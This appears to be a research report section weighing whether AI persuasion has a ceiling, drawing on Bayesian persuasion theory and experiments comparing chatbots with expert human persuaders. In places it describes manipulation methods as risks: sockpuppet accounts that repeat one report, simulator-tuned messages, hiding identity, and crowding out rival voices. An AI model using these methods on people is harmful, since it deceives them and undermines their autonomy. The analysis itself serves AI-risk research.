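10. Will people and institutions adapt faster than AI persuaders improve?

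## Whether persuasion has an upper bound in principle

Economists have worked out an exact limit on persuasion for an idealised listener who reasons perfectly, knows how the persuader chose the evidence and never hears a lie. The theory is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced it with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

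### The prosecutor and the judge

The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of them.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report every result. Out of 100 defendants, his best design flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions, but ignoring it wouldn't help her, because acquitting everyone would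 also produce 30 wrong verdicts.

No investigation can get him more than 60. A rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to what she believed before, since if she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Let p be her starting belief in guilt, t the belief at which she convicts, and q the share of cases in which she reaches t. Even if her belief falls to zero in all the other cases, the average is at least q × t. That average has to equal p, so

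q ≤ p / t, and q can never exceed 1.

In the example, the cap is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If the judge required a 0.9 probability of guilt to convict, the cap would fall to 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The best investigation would then flag the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, so it would produce only about three more convictions than revealing the truth would. The table gives the cap for other cases.

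| Starting belief | Acts at 0.5 | Acts at 0.9 | Acts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

This gives some support to people who expect even a brilliant persuader to fail when asking for a lot. An administrator who thinks there is a 1% chance that a strange request is genuine, and who wants to be 99% sure, should agree about one time in a hundred. But the formula only limits how often a persuader succeeds across many cases. The persuader can still succeed in every case of a certain kind, as the prosecutor does by convicting every guilty defendant. And if the listener is already as sure as they need to be, the persuader can succeed every time.

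Skill can bring a persuader closer to the cap but can't raise it. Finding the best message may take a lot of work, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources needed to produce persuasive messages as a main reason persuasion is difficult. The persuader also has to know what the listener believes. Kosterina's *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) found that a persuader who doesn't know those beliefs and plans for the worst case has to hedge. A more capable agent could overcome both problems but still get no more than 60 defendants convicted.

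The theory describes some real behaviour reasonably well. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* reports a laboratory experiment in which persuaders chose deliberately noisy evidence and listeners followed their suggestions, as the theory predicts.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Allowing the prosecutor to lie doesn't help him if nothing else changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he gains at least as much under their rules as he would in any other form of communication with the same judge. A rational judge who knows that he might lie discounts what he tells her, so lying helps him only if she misjudges how often he lies. If she believes he is using the investigation described above but he secretly flags everyone, she convicts everyone. Much of a listener's protection therefore comes from knowing how the persuader selects what to report, and real listeners seldom know this.

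The cap also depends on the judge's starting belief being right. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty but she thinks it is 30%. The same investigation would flag 77% of them, and she would convict them all. A persuader who knows more about the facts than the listener can therefore expect to exceed the listener's estimate of the cap, though in this example that is partly because more defendants are guilty than the judge believes.

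Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader can't change what the judge cares about. If he could make her more afraid of freeing the guilty, her threshold might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and she would then convict everyone without any evidence. Ordinary persuasion includes changing what people want. Many people have conflicting preferences. Someone who values both privacy and convenience might accept or refuse the same app depending on which of the two a salesman mentions. The formula puts no limit on how far a persuader can move a threshold in these ways.

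Persuaders can also reinterpret facts that the listener already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a listener who accepts whichever interpretation makes the known facts look most likely. In one example, Pat thinks 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. He believes good funds have a 75% chance of a high return in the past year and bad funds a 25% chance. When a fund has had a high return, he thinks it is 43% likely to be good and doesn't invest. A broker then tells him that good funds always have high returns and that bad ones have them slightly less often than he thought. This makes a high return at least as likely as the 35% implied by Pat's own view, so he accepts it. He now thinks the fund is 57% likely to be good, so he invests.

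This kind of persuasion has its own cap. Pat's new belief can't exceed his starting belief divided by the probability he gave the facts beforehand, which is 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%. If he had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the cap would be 33% and the broker would fail. But if the return had been so high that Pat gave it only a 7% chance, the broker could convince him that the fund was certainly good. People are therefore easiest to mislead about events that surprise them. More data doesn't always help them, because a persuader has more options when the facts can be interpreted in many ways.

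Pat's beliefs no longer have to average out to his starting belief, because the broker sees the facts before choosing an explanation. After a low return, which Pat expects 65% of the time, the broker could still raise his belief to 0.2 / 0.65, or 31%. If Pat is right about how often each return occurs and will consider any explanation for it, the broker can raise his average belief to 40%, twice where it started.

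Pat is a naive listener who never thinks of his own interpretation and doesn't trust the broker's explanation any less because it came after the fact. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive when they make listeners more sceptical. But they assume that the persuader can't directly change the listener's starting belief. A persuader that could supply both the starting belief and the interpretation could make someone believe anything, if that person would accept whatever it supplied.

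Poor reasoning doesn't always make people easier to persuade. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out that a persuader does worst with a stubborn listener who never changes her mind and best with a gullible one who adopts any belief she hears. They show that between these extremes, for a broad class of reasoning errors, no kind of listener is easier to persuade in every situation. For example, a judge who starts at 0.3 and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants needs evidence that would take a rational judge to 0.7 before she reaches 0.5. Her cap is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, so her error makes her harder for the prosecutor to persuade.

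Other errors almost remove the cap. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a persuader can get close to its ideal outcome with people who treat related pieces of evidence as independent. If the judge who convicts at 0.9 hears the prosecutor's original report from four witnesses, without realising that they all read the same file, she becomes 93% sure of guilt and convicts 60 defendants instead of 33. With enough repetition, even nearly worthless evidence works. If a report flags all the guilty and 99% of the innocent, repeating it 85 times would get a judge with a threshold of 0.5 to convict 99% of defendants. Few people would fall for 85 copies of one report in a courtroom, but the repetition is harder to notice when an AI runs 85 accounts that seem to belong to different people.

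Azrieli and Das (2025) note in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that releasing information in stages never helps a persuader against a rational listener, and show that it can help against a biased one. Since patience alone adds nothing in the basic theory, any extra power a persuader gains from a long relationship must come from people's mistakes or from changes in whom they trust or what they want.

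A rival persuader can lower the limit. If a defence lawyer can also commission investigations, the two sides end up revealing everything, and the judge convicts only the 30% who are guilty. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that more competition tends to bring out more information when every persuader can produce any kind of evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that, without that condition, more competition could either increase or decrease the information revealed. In the laboratory, Wu and Ye found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did.

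Competition over interpretations has a different effect. When two lawyers argue about what the same evidence means, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a juror who is open to every reading makes the decision he would have made without the evidence. A juror who starts out seeing a 30% chance of guilt would acquit everyone, including the guilty. Rival interpreters keep good evidence from moving him, as well as each other. Either kind of competition limits persuasion only if the listener hears the rival, and a private conversation with a chatbot may include no rival.

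Nobody could fill in the formula for most real questions. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of what the theory implies for persuasive AI, one participant expects that listing the possible states of the world would usually be practically impossible. The judge has only two possibilities to consider, guilt and innocence, while a person deciding whether to trust an AI system has no such short list. The theory shows that a limit can exist and what would change it, but not how close the best human persuaders are to the limit for real people.

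### Arguments that the best humans are near the limit

Some sceptics argue that tasks differ in how much they reward skill. A careful adult can always draw at tic-tac-toe, even against a superintelligence, whereas chess rewards skill far more. The sceptics think that tasks that reward skill tend to have clear rules, objective measures of success and little randomness, and that persuasion has none of these. People's reactions depend on their mood, their friends and the day's news, and people resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. On this view, once a salesman has basic skills, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter more than becoming more skilled.

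Randomness makes a persuader's skill harder to see, but skill still matters. If one persuader succeeds with 2% of the people it approaches and another with 3%, nobody could tell them apart after ten conversations each. After a million each, the better one has about 10,000 more converts. Randomness does more damage to long plans. If a scheme needs ten people to react as predicted, and each prediction is 90% reliable, it works only about 35% of the time. So the argument that randomness limits persuasion is stronger against an AI that manoeuvres a whole government through a chain of private conversations than against one that wins over more people on average.

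Resistance is a better argument for a ceiling than randomness is, because resistance can grow as the persuader succeeds. People may become wary of an agent that is known to be very persuasive, whereas a chess position doesn't become harder to win because the player has won before. The agent would then have to hide its skill or its identity.

The sceptics also point out that history has no clear example of repeatable political genius. Famous leaders mostly rose to power once or twice, and nobody has done it repeatedly in different countries and conditions. The simplest explanation may be that each was the right person at the right time. But few people get the chance to start again elsewhere, because someone who gains power usually keeps it, loses it in disgrace or dies. We would therefore see few repeat winners even if skill mattered a lot. Some people regard Lyndon Johnson as an extraordinary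 political talent, but a career in one country can't show how he would have done in others.

Another argument is that evolution may have left much less room for improvement in persuasion than in arithmetic. Humans have been persuading each other for a very long time, and those who did it well gained allies, mates and status. Multiplying large numbers never brought such advantages, so it is unsurprising that machines quickly surpassed us at it.

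The fact that evolution has already improved human persuasion is a decent reason to expect smaller gains from AI than in arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human ability. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and the most persuasive possible person might not have done so. It also worked with one brain, one lifetime and one reputation per speaker, whereas an AI can remember every conversation, study millions of them and use a different personality in each. Evolution improved running for much longer than speech, yet a car is faster than a cheetah. People also plainly differ in how persuasive they are, whereas we might expect them to be about equal if evolution had brought everyone close to the limit.

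### Arguments that there is a lot of room above them

One argument that superhuman persuasion is possible is that different persuaders succeed with different people. Salesmen, preachers, politicians and cult leaders each have a strong effect on some people and little effect on most. If most people are susceptible to somebody, an agent that combined all these persuaders' talents could persuade far more people than any one of the persuaders could.

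How much an agent would gain by combining the talents of different persuaders depends on whether those persuaders appeal to the same people. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over a tenth of an audience. If each wins over a different tenth, an agent that could copy all ten would win over everyone. If being swayed by one persuader makes a person no more or less likely to be swayed by another, the agent would win over about 65%. If all ten win over the same tenth, the agent would gain nothing by combining their talents. Researchers could measure the overlap by recording people's personalities and views, then sending several very different persuaders to similar groups of them.

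The agent would also have to pick the right approach in advance, because someone who has just rejected it as a preacher may not listen to it as a salesman. Some talents also conflict. Part of a preacher's appeal is that he seems to believe every word, and an agent known for being whatever each listener wants would find it hard to seem that sincere. Adapting to each listener while seeming sincere is easier in private conversations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give cases where a persuader can win over two listeners by telling each of them something different, but not with any message that both hear.

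An AI could also practise on simulated people, trying a million drafts on models of its audience and keeping the best, whereas a human speechwriter can try a few on colleagues. This is perhaps the most plausible way for intelligence to turn into persuasive skill, since it requires only a good enough simulator and no special insight into human nature.

Searching for more persuasive messages has diminishing returns. Suppose the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 10,000 messages would shift opinion by about 3.9 points, and the best of a million, which takes a hundred times as much testing, by about 4.9. The returns would be better if a few messages were far more powerful than the rest, or if the agent used each round of tests to write better messages.

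Simulators also make mistakes, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring message tends to pick one that the simulator overrates. If the simulator's errors in the same example had an SD of three points, the message rated best out of 10,000 would appear to shift opinion by about 12 points but would actually shift it by about 1.2. The simulator's accuracy would then matter much more than the number of tests. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) is an attempt to make simulated listeners behave more like people. It includes a proof that no single account of how people misread evidence gives the best strategy in every situation, so a simulator has to model how particular listeners misread it.

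An agent could correct its simulator by talking to real people, if it had access to enough of them. But learning whether a message still has an effect after a year takes a year, however intelligent the agent is, so it should improve more slowly at producing lasting loyalty than quick agreement. Even if experiments show that larger models are more persuasive than smaller ones, we can't tell from the trend alone where it stops.

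### Which kinds of superhuman persuasion make sense

A machine could persuade better than the best humans under the same conditions even if persuasion had a low ceiling. If the best human prosecutor could convict 55 of 100 defendants, a machine that convicted 58 would be superhuman but gain little. Researchers can test whether a machine outperforms the best humans, as they have in text conversations with expert canvassers.

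The idea of a perfect persuader, one that always finds the best thing to say to a given listener through a given channel, is also coherent, but such a persuader would often fail. It would get a conviction one time in three from the judge who demands a probability of 0.9, though it might never fail with listeners who trust it completely. Its power therefore depends on who is listening and what they already believe.

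No amount of intelligence can guarantee that an agent will persuade its listener whatever the opposition. Suppose two agents could each persuade anyone of anything, and they argued opposite sides of a yes-or-no decision to the same person. She can't do both things, so at least one agent must fail. This doesn't rule out an agent that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything when nobody competent is arguing back, which would still be dangerous. Such an agent could gain more from controlling who else gets to speak than from becoming more persuasive.

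Some disagreements about superhuman persuasion come from different definitions of persuasion. One person who had dismissed the idea changed his mind when he learned that others counted bribery, blackmail and drugs as persuasion. The definition used here excludes all three.

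## How far one conversation with an AI moves opinions

In recent experiments, one conversation with an AI typically moved people's stated opinions on a political issue by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately afterwards. Human experts who chatted by text with similar people moved them less. We need to know why AI did better and how much of the effect lasts before we can judge what these results mean for a ceiling on persuasion.

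### Evidence from older models

Until recently, experiments had not clearly shown that AI persuades better than people do. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for direct comparisons of AI and human persuasion published up to May 2025 and found seven studies that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

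That average combines very different experiments. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from experiments in which people read a single message instead of having a conversation. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, conversations did much better than single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such a complicated analysis.

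Larger experiments since then also suggest that conversation helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points in conversation and 6 points with a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies. A small study can easily miss a difference of 3 points, which may explain the disagreement.

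### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the main ways of making an AI more persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a phone to the largest commercial systems of early 2025.

Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with only about 1.6 more points. The commercial models, which their developers had refined in different ways, showed no reliable trend when taken separately. If the overall trend continued, adding 10 points to a leading model's 10.6 through size alone would take about two million times as much computing.

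Developers can gain more through post-training, the stage after initial training that shapes how a model behaves. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers then trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. In a more successful method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, estimated how far each draft would change the person's mind. Sending the best-scoring draft added 2.3 points for open models, and made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

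Instructions also mattered. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate canvassers who listen and swap personal stories, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

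This extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

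### Elections and campaign advertisements

People usually have firmer views about who should lead their country than about a particular policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

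In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher if their chatbot had argued for her than if it had argued for Donald Trump. The equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. The differences were much larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki). Each figure combines the effect of a chatbot arguing for the candidate with the effect of one arguing for the opponent. The change from before to after the conversation was smaller. For example, Harris gained 2.1 points among people whose chatbot supported her, and Poilievre gained 7.2 among people whose chatbot supported him.

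Rand told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the idea that it is exceedingly difficult to change people's minds about politics. The American results support this only weakly, because nearly everyone kept their original choice. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), one referee of an early draft that covered only the United States doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a preference scale would matter in an election full of competing messages. The Canadian and Polish results are harder to dismiss, because the shifts were larger than the margin in many elections. But they are based on intentions people stated right after a conversation in which nobody argued the other side.

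*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments, which covered seven models and 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted 13.6% of people, against an estimated 5.9% for a video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to load, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study.

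The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. AI's lead over the videos therefore comes partly from taking more of people's time. A campaign that could get voters to watch ten minutes of its videos might close some of the gap.

### AI against expert humans

It is fairer to compare humans and AI on the same task with the same kind of listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the revised report of the earlier-mentioned contest with debaters and canvassers. In its first three studies, people discussed one of 10 British policy proposals by text with a human or an AI, without being told which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

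The researchers made an unusual effort to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The most persuasive people in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

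| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same study, which led them by 6.0 points before coaching. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

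Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

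The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

### Why AI won

The researchers think AI's advantage came from making more checkable factual claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. The debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

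Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell about half as much.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have had more effect. Chen and colleagues also gave their seven models the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In their second experiment, the instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Across 4,790 of their conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how far people's opinions moved.

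These results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was in each conversation rather than counting claims. Their strongest predictor was a call to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this to someone who already seems convinced. The experiment with the slowed AI is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. But the restriction changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment shows only that long, fast messages help.

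Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up. This counts somewhat against the theory of epistemic vigilance, though Mercier could reply that a mistaken view on national policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it. The experiments don't show whether people would be as careless with a claim that put their own savings at risk.

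### What remains after months

Most of the effect disappears within about a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the American election study, about a third remained after a similar time, according to the referees' summary.

In September 2026, the researchers again surveyed 2,782 participants from the contest with experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and the confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the estimate that 14% of AI's effect persisted is rough.

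The remaining effect is larger than it would be if the effect shrank by the same proportion each month. If 40% survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. The follow-up suggests that much of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts, though the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

A persuader who could talk to someone repeatedly might not need the effect of each conversation to last. In the simple model from the start of this report, if a monthly conversation added 12.9 points and 40% of the total shift survived until the next one, the total would level off at about 21 points. None of these experiments tested whether later conversations add as much as the first.

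### Objections to the experiments

Participants had signed up for surveys and were paid to talk about politics. The researchers reply that AI's lead over humans was clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined and also held in people's first session. They accept that people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their participants could have left after two turns and still been paid, yet stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people found the conversations interesting once they had started, but not that strangers would start one unprompted.

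Participants might also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers reply that this would not easily explain an effect that lasted several months. That is a good reason to think the 2 points of change that remained were real, but it doesn't support the 11 points that had disappeared.

The persuaders were all strangers to their listeners, and the researchers concede that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested.

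The restriction to text is a more serious problem, because AI's advantage seems to depend on how fast it writes. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, an AI couldn't talk much faster than a human and still be understood. The researchers point to studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text and attentive listening on video calls added nothing. They make it less likely that human warmth would erase AI's advantage, but they don't show that the advantage would last if people could talk at full speed. A human would still have to remember the facts, which an AI does more easily.

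The chat system also slowed the human persuaders down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using text written by AI, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results support only the conclusion that AI beats experts who compose every message by hand.

In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This counts against another worry, that the researchers set a contest in reciting facts, which suits AI.

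### What this means for a ceiling

The human persuaders differed surprisingly little. Within each group, the standard deviation in skill seems to have been only about 0.7 points. The best human persuader moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI average in the first two studies. The AI results show that one conversation can move people further than the human results alone would suggest. The humans may have performed alike because typing speed limited them all, and AI did better once it wasn't held to their speed.

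At human speed and length, though, AI was no better than the coached debaters. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that these models had no special insight into what to say. A much more capable system might do better with the same number of words, and researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If AI under these limits still only matched the debaters as its other abilities improved, the case for a ceiling on persuasive skill would be much stronger.

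Adding more claims has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If each tripling added the same amount, the next 4 points would take more than 100 claims. The unrestricted AI already wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at a normal pace. So people's reading speed limits how much an AI can gain by writing more, unless it can hold their attention for longer.

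None of this shows that persuasiveness has stopped rising. It increases slowly with model size, with no visible limit, and nobody has published a series of tests in which better models were given the same task and stopped becoming more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a 15.9-point effect for the combination of mid-2025 models. That is slightly larger than the effect of the newer models that beat the experts, but the issues and control groups differed too much to treat this as a plateau.

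How much more persuasive an AI could become also depends on why extra claims help, and the researchers offer three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make a case look strong. In both cases a persuader would need to make many claims, and people's reading speed would limit its effect. The third possibility is that most claims do nothing for a given reader, and making many raises the chance of including the one that matters to that person. An AI that knew which claim to start with could then have the same effect in a few sentences.

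## Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

Personalization means adapting a message to data about the individual. A persuader who knew a listener well might skip the arguments that wouldn't persuade that person and start with the one that would. A campaign for more spending on buses, for example, could choose messages by group, telling drivers about congestion and students about fares. It could also match personality, showing a lively advertisement to sociable people and a reassuring one to anxious people. People usually call both of these methods microtargeting. The campaign could also use stated views, so that a man who opposes the spending because of his taxes gets an answer about taxes. A chatbot could adapt during the conversation, dropping the tax argument if he dismisses it and trying another.

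### Facebook advertisements and Cambridge Analytica

Much of the fear about personal data comes from research on Facebook. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports that an algorithm given 300 of a person's "likes" can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Accuracy is measured by agreement with the person's own answers to a questionnaire. A personality score may be a poor guide to which message would change the person's mind, which is what a persuader needs to know.

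In 2017 Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported that advertisements sell more when they match the viewer's personality. They used social media likes to find people who were probably high or low in extraversion or openness to new experiences, then showed them advertisements that suited or clashed with that trait. The field experiments covered more than 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. Matched advertisements led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

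Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook doesn't show an advertisement to a random sample of the chosen audience. Its delivery system shows the advertisement to more people like those who are responding to it. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales may come from who saw each one. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but randomly assigning people to advertisements would have settled the question.

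The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The firm told clients that it could work out voters' personalities and choose messages to suit them. After examining the firm's files, Britain's data-protection regulator reported in 2020 that some of the firm's own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The firm's access to the data is not evidence that the data changed anyone's vote.

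Later studies of personality matching are better controlled but often use a weaker measure. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small, consistent advantage for matched political advertisements in four studies. It estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move about 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of a five-point scale. But that scale measures how persuasive people found the advertisement, not whether it changed their minds. Warnings don't seem to remove the advantage. It persisted despite a pop-up message about the targeting in three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025).

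### Political messages for different groups

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested political messages on a sample of people and used machine learning to estimate which message worked best on which kind of person. Targeting messages this way was on average at least 70% more persuasive than simpler strategies. If an untargeted message moved people 3 points, a targeted one would move them about 5. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and targeting on several traits did no better than targeting on one. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," apparently meaning the kind that combines many traits.

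Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could do the tailoring itself. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. Some participants read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had written for a person with up to nine of their traits. Others read a generic message, or one written for someone with different traits. The table gives the shift, in points, compared with people who read nothing.

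| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic message was clearly better on China and NATO, but the overall difference between tailored and generic messages could be due to chance. Each extra fact about the reader added only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the best arguments may be the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for a stereotype that put off real members of the group.

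Argyle and colleagues found much the same in experiments on immigration and on teaching about politics in schools, with more than 1,800 people in each. When GPT-4 knew people's party, religion, income and other details, its messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a benefit of half a point.

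### Debates and conversations

The most widely cited evidence for personalization is a debate experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Nine hundred Americans spent ten minutes arguing a randomly chosen side of an issue against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it, though they had no extra time to read it.

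*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdraws the researchers' original claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without, because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with personal data, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the benefit could be large or zero. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat untrained human debaters, but we can't tell whether the data was the reason.

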